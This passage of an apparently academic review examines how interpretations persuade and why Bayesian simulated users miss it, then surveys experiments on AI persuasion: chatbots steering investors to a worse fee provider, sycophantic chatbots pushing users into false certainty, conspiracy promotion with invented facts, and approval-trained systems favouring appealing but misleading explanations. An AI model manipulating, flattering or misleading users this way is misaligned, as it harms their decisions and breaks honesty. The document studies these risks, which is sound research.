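A competing story did more to restrain the advisers. When an adviser knew that the investor would also see a rival story, and that story fitted the data well, she made her own story fit better and exaggerated less, as the theory predicts. But the restraint depended on the rival story's fit rather than its accuracy, so a true story that fitted the data poorly would restrain her very little.

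In the follow-up, registered in February 2025, Barron and Fries planned to test stronger protections on 720 people. One group would learn the adviser's incentives in every round. A second would read a page explaining that some advisers gain from misleading them. As they made each estimate, they would also see a reminder of whether their own adviser had a conflict of interest and that she knew nothing they didn't. A third group would give their own estimates first, and the last would repeat the original condition. The registry shows no results, so it is still unclear whether such an explicit warning works better than disclosure alone.

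### Stories that outlast a correction

Correcting a false claim is another obvious protection. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) tested how well correction works when the claim comes with a story, meaning an account of a particular event. The paper treats a story as a piece of data and distinguishes it from a narrative, which tells people how to interpret data. The experiment is about vivid detail rather than fit, and its results show a way for a sender to shift beliefs that a theory based on fit leaves out.

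In one experiment, 1,500 people online estimated what share of the analysts who had assessed an invented company thought well of it. Participants first saw one analyst's opinion, either as a bare verdict that the company was good or bad, or with a short account supporting the verdict. They knew there was a 50% chance that the opinion was about a different company. After giving a first estimate, they learned whether it was, and then estimated again.

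Once someone knows that the opinion was about another company, it should no longer affect her estimate. A verdict alone still moved estimates about 1 percentage point in its direction, while a verdict with a story moved them 4.2 points. The effect was somewhat larger on video than in text, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The effect remained when the correction appeared on the same screen as the question and when participants had to confirm that they had read it, so they had not simply missed it. It remained even when they knew from the start that the story was about another company. Participants gave their estimates right after reading the correction, so they had not forgotten it either.

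Musolff and colleagues suggest that a story leads people to imagine the company and think of similar ones, which shifts their prior about what such companies are usually like. When the correction arrives, people discard what they learned from the analyst's verdict, but the shift in their prior remains. Memory matters in this account only because the story affects which examples come to mind.

Two more experiments support that explanation. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the stories with neutral ones that neither praised nor criticized the company, the extra effect disappeared. They also asked people to describe the company aloud after the correction, and analyzed their tone of voice, ignoring the words. The tone matched the direction of the discredited opinion about twice as strongly after a story as after a bare verdict.

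Participants were also more confident in their estimates after a false story than after a false verdict, although the estimates were less accurate. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. The rest came from people who knew it had but did not fully correct for it, so making people aware of a story's influence may not be enough to remove it.

Irrelevant details can work against a sender. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave laboratory participants real evidence mixed with irrelevant narrative details, which moved their beliefs toward complete uncertainty. This may be compatible with the results of Musolff and colleagues, whose stories worked only when they praised or criticized the company. A sender who adds narrative details to a sound argument could therefore weaken it, unless the details favor the same conclusion.

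## Why can a Bayesian user with a fixed prior not represent this channel?

Developers increasingly test and train AI systems on simulated users because conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect. A simulated user is a program that writes the human side of a conversation and often judges how well the AI system did. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that reply to an assistant and evaluate it after every turn. Developers can use such judgments to compare systems or as rewards in training.

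Simulated users are far from perfect imitations of real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users built on language models. On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while people scored 93 when compared with each other. The simulated users were too cooperative and too generous in their ratings.

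Simulated users in persuasion research also need a rule for changing their beliefs, and researchers often choose Bayes' rule. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) follows Kamenica and Gentzkow in casting one language model as a prosecutor and another as a judge, with a shared prior. The paper instructs the judge to update by Bayes' rule and the prosecutor to choose which evidence to present "and how to frame it." If the judge did follow Bayes' rule, framing that carried no information would not change its beliefs. A language model may not follow the rule exactly, and the paper's analysis doesn't depend on it doing so. But a program that did follow the rule would not capture anything that model persuasion adds.

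### One prior, set in advance

A simulated user with a fixed joint prior assigns a probability to every combination of a state and a model before the conversation starts, then updates these probabilities only by Bayes' rule. This user is more flexible than Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge because it can be unsure which model is right and learn about that from the data.

Suppose it has seen the data and a sender then proposes a model. The proposal is one more observation, so for each combination of state and model,

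probability after the proposal ∝ P(proposal | state, model, data) × probability after the data

If the sender would have said the same thing about these data whatever the truth was, the first factor is the same for every combination of state and model. It cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, so the user's beliefs do not change. The proposal can change them only if it depends on something the sender knows about the state or the model beyond the data. In that case the proposal is testimony, and the sender is persuading with information.

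The entrepreneur with two failures followed by three successes shows the difference. One fixed-prior user starts with 20% on each of five possibilities: no change in the success rate, or a change after the first, second, third or fourth startup. After seeing the record, this user puts 49% on a change after the second startup and 10% on no change, and forecasts a 74% chance that the next startup will succeed. Another user starts with 90% on no change and 2.5% on each of the other possibilities. After seeing the same record, this user still puts 80% on no change and forecasts a 61% chance of success.

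The sender now says that only the last three startups count. He has seen only the record, and he would make this claim whether or not it was true. Neither user changes their estimate, because each had already considered the sender's model and allowed for how well it fits the record. The receiver who had not thought of that model raises their estimate from 57% to 80%.

The fixed-prior users would change their forecasts if they thought the sender might know more than they do. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that he is an insider who knows when the rate changed, if it did, and honestly reports it. Otherwise, he is a salesman who always says that the last three count. They are twice as likely to hear this claim if it is true as if it is false, so their forecasts rise from 74% to 76% and from 61% to 63%. If he said instead that the rate had never changed, they would know he was the insider,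 and both forecasts would fall to 57%.

Bauch and Foerster (2024) find that a receiver who knows the sender's incentives is harder to persuade than a naive one, but would sometimes be better off naive.

### What the fixed-prior user cannot do

Three kinds of response are impossible for this user:

- **Expecting its beliefs to drift one way.** Its posteriors must average to its prior over everything it might see or hear. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) builds this requirement into its test of AI persuaders, as a condition that every feasible set of beliefs must satisfy.
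- **Reviving a state with zero probability.** Nothing the sender says or shows can raise a zero.
- **Responding to an interpretation as such.** It can respond to what a proposal reveals about the sender's knowledge, but not to the proposal's fit, which it has already taken into account.

People do drift, and in the experiment by Aina and Schneider, half of the pairs of answers moved the same way whichever color the ball was. The entrepreneur's investor would drift too if a sender always explained the record. Suppose that for each of the 32 possible records of five startups, the entrepreneur picks the most favorable change in the success rate that the investor will accept. Her forecasts then average 56.5%, weighted by how often each record comes up under the true model. An opponent doing the same in the other direction would lower the average to 43.5%. Both fixed-prior users average 50% with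 either sender or with none.

People also respond to interpretations from senders who have no extra information. In Barron and Fries's study, investors moved their estimates about 5 percentage points toward those of an adviser who they knew had seen only the same ten results. Even if the investors did so only because they trusted her to have studied the results more carefully, a Bayesian user with a fixed prior could not respond for that reason, because it has already worked out everything the results imply.

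### Distorted rules and fixed networks

Replacing Bayes' rule with something more human doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out that developers use simulated people for safety evaluations and training but rarely cover the range of ways people update. They gave language models four rules to follow, using evidence from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The first was Bayes' rule. Under the second, the receiver moved only part of the way from a reference belief, such as the prior, to the Bayesian answer. Under the third, how far she moved depended on how much she wanted to keep her old belief. The fourth, named after the economist David Grether, raised the prior and the likelihood to powers, so that she could give either one too much or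 too little weight.

Pat, the fund investor, has a prior of 20%, and Bayes' rule raises his belief to 43% after a high return. If he moves only halfway from his prior to that belief, he reaches 31%. If he squares the likelihoods, as an overreacting receiver in Grether's model might, he reaches 69% and invests even if the broker says nothing. Under this last rule, his beliefs average 26% over high and low years, so a distorted rule can make beliefs drift from the prior on average. But each rule takes the prior and the likelihoods as given, so none of them uses the broker's claim about how often bad funds have high years.

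Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some theories of how people process information don't fit this format, and they mostly leave those aside. They do include several kinds of receiver, and small models trained to persuade this mix changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on Bayesian receivers, even when the target was a different language model, GPT-5-mini.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user with more internal structure. The user's beliefs form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which beliefs affect which, and each belief has a table of probabilities. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, one related belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model draws the diagram before the conversation starts. During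 the conversation, the program splits each message into claims, decides which beliefs each claim bears on, and combines the claim's relevance and rhetorical strength into a force between 0 and 1. If a claim has a force of 0.5 and fully supports the persuader's side, the program multiplies the weight of the states in which the targeted belief is true by 1.5. It then rescales the probabilities and writes a reply.

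This user isn't a strict Bayesian, because how much a claim moves it doesn't depend on what the persuader knows or how likely he was to make the claim anyway. A persuader who keeps making supportive claims can therefore push the user's beliefs the same way at every turn, causing them to drift. The user still can't adopt a new model, because a claim about how two beliefs are connected can change the probabilities but can't add or reverse an arrow in the diagram. The user also has no data for a proposed model to explain, so it can't judge the model by its fit. Moore and colleagues suggest that future work let the diagram change, and they cite Eliaz and Spiegler's competing narratives as the kind of persuasion this would capture.

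Tests of this simulator are encouraging but limited. A language model rated how human the conversations looked, giving the network user 81 out of 100, real people 80, and two ordinary language-model users about 64. Moore and colleagues also started each simulator from the beliefs of particular people and compared the outcomes, but only for one claim. The errors were nearly the same, at 0.143 for the network user and 0.145 for both of the others.

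Unlike the fixed-prior user, the ordinary simulators were too easily persuaded. Moore and colleagues tested them with a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false." The simulators changed their beliefs more in response to it than to GPT-5's arguments, and in one case a belief went from 0.03 to 0.92. A simulator that responds to a proposed model may therefore be responding only to the fact that someone asserted something.

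### Would a larger prior cover everything?

A defender of the fixed prior could say that these examples only show that the prior left out some possibilities. If the user assigned some probability to every state and every model, no sender could present a possibility it had not already considered. The user could also be modeled as trusting senders, so that it would respond to their proposals as people do.

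Trust in the sender can reproduce almost any single response, but the trust required can be extreme. Suppose a user puts 90% on "no change" and then hears that only the last three startups count. To reach a forecast of 79%, the user would have to think the sender about 165 times as likely to make that claim if it is true as if it is false. The user would need to be 99.4% sure that the sender was the honest insider and not the salesman, whereas the receiver in the theory has no view about the sender at all. That receiver starts with a forecast of exactly 57%, and no amount of trust could move a Bayesian user who started there. Every model with a change implies a higher forecast, so a user at 57% must have given all of them zero probability.

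In effect, the receiver in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory gives equal prior probability to every model she has heard and zero to the rest. Before the sender speaks, the investor's prior over models is 100% on "no change." Afterward it is 50% on "no change" and 50% on the sender's model. Each is an ordinary prior, but no Bayesian update leads from the first to the second, so the message has changed the prior itself.

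Replacing zero probabilities with very small ones doesn't solve the problem either, because a receiver who gives a state a tiny probability can behave quite differently from one who rules it out. The online appendix to Galperti has an example with two states. The sender correctly thinks them equally likely, while the receiver gives the second one only a small probability. The receiver takes one extreme action if his belief in the second state is below one third, a middle action if it is between one third and two thirds, and the opposite extreme if it is higher. The sender gets 1 from the middle action, 0 from the extreme where the receiver starts, and −1 from the other.

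To get the middle course, she designs an investigation that always gives a certain result in the second state and occasionally gives it in the first. She makes these false alarms just common enough for the receiver's belief to stop at one third:

| Receiver's prior on the second state | False alarms in the first state | Sender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 0.61 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.51 |
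| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.501 |
| 0 | No rate works | 0 |

The sender's payoff approaches one half as the receiver's prior on the second state shrinks toward zero, but it is zero when the prior is exactly zero. A receiver who rules out the second state attributes a result to the first state if it can occur there, however rarely, so his belief stays at zero. If the result never occurs in the first state, he abandons his worldview and becomes certain of the second, which is the outcome the sender likes least. She can't move him to a belief in between, so she does best by showing him nothing.

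The jump is this stark because the sender wants the middle course. But it means a developer can't treat a user with a prior of 0.1% as a good approximation to a person who rules the state out. A persuader tuned on that user would learn to produce nearly conclusive evidence, which wouldn't persuade the person. Here the larger prior makes the user easier to persuade than the person, whereas in the entrepreneur example it makes the user harder to persuade. A developer therefore couldn't correct the results by adding or subtracting a constant.

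Representing the user with a large prior also means assuming that they have already worked out what every model implies. Standard theories make the same assumption about people, but Wojtowicz points out that noticing patterns and discarding bad explanations takes time. In his formal version, a model is a selection from the available facts, so 30 facts allow more than a billion models. Finding a persuasive one can be much harder than checking it. He compares this to mathematics, where a proof can change the mind of someone who already accepts all the axioms. Similarly, a lawyer's account of 30 exhibits can change the mind of a juror who has already seen them all.

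This argument is strongest when there are many interacting facts. Wojtowicz notes that some problems are easy, such as picking the highest of a set of independent measurements to make an average look high. The example of the entrepreneur's five startups is also easy, since a program can quickly list the models. But that program represents an investor who had already thought of every model, unlike the investor who changed her mind. Reserving some probability for "something else" doesn't help either, because the user would have to decide how well models it can't list explain the data.

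### Bayesian users can still be misled

A user with a fixed prior can still be fooled with information. Two papers from early 2026 use ideal Bayesian users to study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with what people tell them. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why some people became certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot.

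The user starts out 50% confident in a false claim. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion drawn from her current beliefs. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports on one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates correctly on that assumption. Each report multiplies or divides her odds on the claim by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of it once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it.

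Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was impartial, the user almost never became 99% sure of the false claim. When it was sycophantic in every round, she became that sure half the time, depending on which opinion she voiced first. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one round out of ten misled her significantly more often than an impartial one.

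Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence helped but didn't remove the effect. Suppose it is always sycophantic but reports only true evidence. When the user voices the false view, at least one of the two pieces supports it 64% of the time. When she voices the true view, she hears evidence against it only if both pieces point that way, which happens 16% of the time. If b is her belief in the false claim, the share of reports that support it is therefore

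0.16 + 0.48b

This passes one half when b reaches 71%. Beyond that point, true evidence pushes her further into error on balance.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that chatbots can be sycophantic and learns from the conversation how sycophantic this one is. She is much safer. She starts with a flat prior over the degree of sycophancy and models the chatbot correctly in every other respect, so Bayes' rule guarantees that, averaged over all degrees, she becomes 99% sure of the false claim in at most one in 99 conversations. But her risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, she usually noticed the sycophancy. A chatbot that selected true evidence harmed her more than one that made evidence up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

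The sycophantic chatbot persuades with information, which a fixed-prior user can represent. The warning about sycophancy instead offers the user a new model of where her evidence comes from. If her prior gives sycophancy zero probability, no message can lead her to consider it possible through Bayesian updating. Chandra and colleagues therefore had to build two users with different priors to compare people who have and haven't heard the warning. They describe ideal Bayesians as an upper bound on how well people can resist sycophancy. That bound is of very little use for interpretations that carry no information, because the fixed-prior user resists them completely.

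*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies a chatbot that makes up examples to fit the user's guess about a rule. The user draws a guess from her current beliefs, and the chatbot draws an example from the guess. Averaged over guesses, the examples come up exactly as often as she already expected, so her beliefs don't change on average. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit her guess and tends to grow more confident in it, while the population as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

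One experiment tested this by asking 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. A chatbot gave them further examples over three rounds. Of the participants who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those whose chatbot chose examples to confirm their guesses and 5.9% of those with an ordinary chatbot. More people dropped out of the random group than the others, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

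The theory and the experiment may involve slightly different failures. The Bayesian user has every candidate rule in mind from the start and fails because her examples don't distinguish between them. A participant who guessed "goes up by two" may never have thought of "any even numbers." If he saw an example like 2, 8, 14, he would have to look for a new rule, whereas she would only shift weight between rules she already had. A chatbot could also have suggested the right rule without giving another example, but the Bayesian user would have learned from that only if she thought the chatbot had information about which rule was right.

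### A user whose set of models grows

A simulated user could represent model persuasion if messages were able to add models to its set. One way to build it would be as follows:

1. Give the user a prior over states, a record of data and a default model. Store a weight for each other model it could understand, according to how plausible it would find that model on first hearing it, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest. The user ignores a model's weight until somebody mentions the model.
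2. Sort each message by what it contains: a new fact, a new state, a proposed model or a bare assertion. Add facts to the data. When a message raises a new state, make room for it by scaling down the old ones.
3. Add any proposed model to the set, and multiply the stored weight of every model in the set by its fit.
4. Either adopt the model with the highest result or average the models by their results. Some simulated users should do one and some the other, since only a third of the answers in Aina and Schneider's main study followed the best-fitting model.
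5. Update on the data, choose an action, and keep the enlarged set for the next message.

With equal stored weights, such users give these forecasts for the entrepreneur's next startup:

| Models the sender has mentioned | Fixed prior, equal weights | Fixed prior, 90% on no change | Growing set, averages | Growing set, selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 61% | 57% | 57% |
| Only the last three count | 74% | 61% | 76% | 80% |
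| All four possible changes | 74% | 61% | 74% | 80% |

Once the averaging user has heard every model, it agrees with a fixed-prior user that gave the models equal weights from the start. The fixed prior therefore describes a user at the end of a thorough debate fairly well, but it doesn't show how the user got there or what happens if the user hears only one side. The result also depends on the stored weights. If the user finds "no change" nine times as plausible as the sender's model, it stays at 57% when it selects one model and moves to 65% when it averages them.

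A test on this user would hold the record fixed and vary the message. The user would know that the sender had seen only the record. The sender would either merely assert that the next startup will succeed, propose a model that fits the record well and predicts success, or propose a model that fits badly but makes the same prediction. The effect of interpretation is how much further the user's forecast moves after the well-fitting model than after the other two messages, and it is zero for a user with a fixed prior. The bare assertion is included to guard against the fault that Moore and colleagues found in ordinary simulators.

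The test should also run over all possible records, to measure whether the user's beliefs drift in the sender's favor. If the selecting user gave all the models equal stored weights, its average forecast would be the 56.5% calculated above.

A change in the user's forecast doesn't by itself show that the sender has done harm. If the entrepreneur's success rate really had changed after his second failure, the investor who moved from 57% to 80% would be better informed. To avoid counting good explanations as manipulation, the test needs to include some cases where the default model is right and others where the proposed one is, and score how close the user's final forecast is to the true model's.

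Finally, real people should see the same records and messages. The comparison by Moore and colleagues, which starts simulators from the beliefs of particular people, is a good template, but the simulators would also have to match the models those people have in mind. Identifying those models is awkward, because listing them in a questionnaire would also suggest them to people. Asking people to explain the record in their own words, as Charles and Kendall did with their tables, would avoid this.

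If the user is built on a language model, the training data probably include most of the explanations a sender might offer, and the language model may produce them unprompted. The program would have to store the user's list of models separately and use the language model only to sort messages and write replies. It would also need to store a weight for each model that matches how plausible people find it, and researchers would have to estimate these weights from experiments.

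## Could AI explanations persuade in this way?

When someone asks an AI assistant to interpret their test results or accounts, the assistant is in much the same position as Pat's broker, who had seen last year's return before she explained it. Many experiments show that chatbots can change people's minds, but most let the chatbot introduce new facts along with new interpretations, so they can't show how much each contributed. One recent experiment comes closer to separating the two, because the participants had every relevant fact before they asked for advice.

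### Two providers, one index

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people online to set up a savings plan. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, and decided once how many to put into an index fund every period. She then saw the fees of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

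Which provider is better depends only on how much she invests. If she invests 45 units each period, A leaves her 43 × 0.91, or 39.1 units before any growth, and B leaves her 39 × 0.97, or 37.8. If she invests 100, A leaves her 89.2 and B leaves her 91.2. The index then multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so the market doesn't affect which provider leaves her with more. A is better for anyone investing up to 66 units, and B for anyone investing 67 or more.

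Some investors could then consult GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI language model, which had the investor's amount and both sets of fees. Greubel and colleagues randomly instructed it to steer each investor toward A or B in messages of at most three short sentences, but didn't give it arguments to use. They presented it to some investors as a neutral AI adviser. They told others that it came from their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which provider the investor chose. Other investors talked to a human adviser, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider the adviser had to promote.

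Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The table shows the share who chose the better provider after each kind of advice.

| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
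| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbots clearly had more influence than the ordinary participants. Their lead over the professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional.

Among investors who should have chosen B, 87.7% did so without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted A. Many of these mistakes cost little, though, since someone who invests 80 units a period loses only about 1% by choosing A. Among investors who should have chosen A, only 28.1% did so without advice. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people just look for the lower management fee, which is always B's. When a chatbot promoted A to the investors who should have chosen it, between 74% and 86% did.

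### What the bank's customers knew

Telling investors about the bank's interest did not make its chatbot less persuasive. But they learned only that the bonus depended on their choice, not which choice would earn it. Other researchers have tried blunter warnings with political chatbots. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the chatbot was less persuasive when participants first saw a card that disclosed its aim and reproduced its instructions word for word. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning also gave people some protection against persuasion. One of its studies added the chatbot's specific motives to a general warning.

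Disclosure may therefore work better when it tells people what the chatbot is trying to persuade them of. This is an inference from studies that differ in many other ways, including their subject. Disclosure also did little for the investors whom Barron and Fries paired with human advisers.

Greubel and colleagues propose a different protection, under which a firm should not recommend a product if an equivalent one never pays less and sometimes pays more, unless the firm can document why this client is an exception. This rule would catch the worse provider in their experiment, but not a misleading account of an entrepreneur's five startups, because no calculation shows which account is right.

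### What the transcripts can show

The investors already had the fee information, so the chatbot could offer no new facts about the providers unless it made something up. The investors were like the juror in Wojtowicz's theory, who has seen all the exhibits but has not worked out what they imply. The chatbot could still change how an investor understood the fees. For example, it could tell someone investing 80 units that B takes 24 units more in commission over the six periods, which is true but leads to the wrong choice.

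She might also have ignored the explanation and followed the recommendation because she assumed a computer had done the sum correctly. In that case, she treated the advice as testimony. No group in the experiment received a recommendation without an explanation, so we can't tell whether participants relied on the explanation or just trusted the computer.

Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort the arguments in the transcript of each conversation, and two human reviewers agreed with 90% of its labels in a sample. AI advisers made arguments based on fees in 90.8% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 80.5%. But this label covers both sound and misleading arguments, so it doesn't show whether an investor came to see the fees differently.

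Advisers who clearly recommended a provider succeeded about 35 percentage points more often than those who didn't. Once the analysis accounted for that, arguing from the fees added less than 2 points. This is weak evidence that the recommendation mattered more than the explanation, because the advisers chose for themselves what to say and the margin of error on the second figure is about 13 points either way.

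Greubel and colleagues also asked GPT-5 mini to rate how persuasive each adviser sounded on a scale from 1 to 9. AI advisers averaged 6.2 and humans 4.7. Controlling for these ratings cut the difference in success between AI and human advisers from 12.2 points to 2.2, but the difference was 6.3 points when they also controlled for features of the language. A high rating means that the advice sounded convincing to another AI system, but doesn't explain why. They acknowledge that their experiment doesn't identify the mechanism and that the "AI" label may have had its own effect.

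Separate evidence suggests that knowing a reply comes from an AI can itself affect how persuasive it is. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so participants may have seen little point in arguing with it.

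### Which of the theory's conditions do assistants meet?

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's sender is good at finding models and sees the data before proposing one. He can also speak privately to receivers, who judge a model by how well it fits the data. The evidence that AI assistants meet these conditions is uneven.

**Finding models.** GPT-5 mini could argue for either provider without help. When Greubel and colleagues asked it which provider was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 test cases, so it could presumably have given sound advice in nearly all the conversations where it gave bad advice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems took less than a second to produce replies that averaged 294 words, while champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. These results don't directly measure how well an AI system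 can find a model that fits given data, but an AI system can probably find a good one in many cases, because it can write many candidate explanations and keep the best.

**Seeing the data first.** An assistant usually meets this condition because users tend to describe a situation before asking about it, so it can fit its explanation to facts it has already seen. Aina's sender has to speak before the data arrive, a disadvantage that an assistant rarely faces. But the assistant knows only the facts that the user includes, and she may compare its explanation with facts she left out. It also has to guess her default model, unless she explains how she sees the matter or it asks her.

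**Private tailoring.** An assistant can give Pat one explanation and Oscar another, and neither will know what the other was told unless they discuss it. So far, tailoring has added little persuasive effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots information about the people they were talking to, including their initial opinion and their reasons for it. This increased persuasion by 0.4 percentage points on average, and never by more than 1. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored or interactive AI messages had little more effect than a single generic one.

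These results are evidence against the idea that AI persuasion depends on knowing the individual. They are less informative about the theory, in which privacy matters only if receivers differ in both their priors and their default models. Political tailoring usually draws on a person's opinions, age or party. An assistant explaining someone's own medical results has to tailor its answer, since there is no generic version to compare it with.

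**A receiver who judges by fit.** The evidence for this condition comes mainly from experiments with human advisers or no adviser, in which some people adopted the best-fitting model and many didn't. None of the AI experiments described here varied how well an explanation fitted facts participants already had. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that people could hardly tell when an AI system was giving them false information. The share of its claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether they thought it had made things up. But checking a new claim requires outside knowledge, which a user doesn't need when comparing an explanation with facts she already has.

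If people argue less with an AI, as Tomaino reports, they may also think of fewer rival explanations. That would make them more like the receiver in the theory, who never comes up with a model of her own. But a user can easily ask the same assistant for the best case against what it has just said.

### What approval and sales reward

An assistant could learn to offer appealing interpretations even if its developer didn't want it to mislead anyone. Suppose the entrepreneur with two failures and three successes asks an assistant about his sixth startup. It could treat the first five alike, or tell him that he improved after the second failure. He may well rate the second answer higher, because it fits his record better and is better news. Training on such ratings would make answers like it more common, whether or not they were true.

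A system rewarded for sales has a simpler incentive, because it gains from any interpretation that leads to a purchase and loses from a wrong one only if the customer finds out and complains. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot had a large effect whichever provider it favored, so a reward for sales would not have taught it which provider was better.

Approval might do a little more to keep a system honest. Investors gave the neutral chatbot an average satisfaction score of 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot scored 3.98 and 3.76. Investors seem to have had some sense of when the advice was bad, but most were still fairly satisfied with it.

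In another experiment, people rated the misleading chatbot more highly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, and came away trusting AI more. If a developer had used those ratings as a reward, training would have favored arguing for the conspiracy theory. Conspiracy theories also tend to fit the known facts very well, because they can explain even missing evidence as part of the plot. This may be why people liked the chatbot's explanations, but that is only a guess.

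Neither experiment trained a chatbot on people's reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer in 2025, although they rewarded changes in belief rather than approval. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second AI system to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-source chatbots 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, but commercial ones only about 0.6 points more. It also lowered the open-source chatbots' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

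Selecting replies this way added about 1.2 factual claims to each conversation with the open-source chatbots. Across the prompts in the same study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. This comparison is rough, because a relationship between prompts may not hold for selected replies. But the selected replies may have persuaded partly through better explanations, or through better-chosen facts, and we can't tell which from the number of claims.

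### The case for facts

The largest studies suggest that AI systems persuade mainly by supplying information. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots use one of eight strategies to discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults. The most effective strategy, providing many facts and pieces of evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than that basic instruction. Overall, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial systems.

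In the 2026 experiments, AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points more than champion debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached the debaters and made the AI write about as fast and as much as they did. The AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims almost perfectly predicted persuasiveness.

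Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, notes that the chatbots relied most often on politeness, facts and evidence, although they had been instructed to make a respectful, reasoned case. He takes this as good news because it means that AI systems persuade the way anyone else with a good argument does.

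None of these experiments separates the effect of new facts from the effect of new interpretations of facts people already knew. Telling the AI to use more evidence changes both the facts a person hears and the argument that connects them. Moral reframing is not a good test of interpretation either, because it appeals to a person's values and need not change what she thinks the evidence shows. The limit on speed and length also left the AI less room to explain, and under that limit people rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower.

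Counting claims has the same weakness. "Unemployment fell" and "unemployment fell because of the tax cut" are both checkable claims, but only the second interprets a fact the listener may already know. More claims don't always help, either. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or a long list might be more likely to contain the one argument a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

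In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, a sender has more room to persuade when there are more ambiguous facts to interpret. Another possibility, then, is that a chatbot that made 37 claims was supplying both the data and a model for interpreting them. The findings would then be compatible with a role for interpretation, but these experiments provide no direct evidence for it.

### True facts and false conclusions

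Costello and colleagues come closer to separating facts from interpretation. When they let the chatbot lie, it could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. When they told it to give only accurate information, it became much less able to promote the conspiracy. This suggests that much of its ability to promote the conspiracy came from false facts, because it should have kept more of that ability if people were easy to mislead with a clever reading of true ones.

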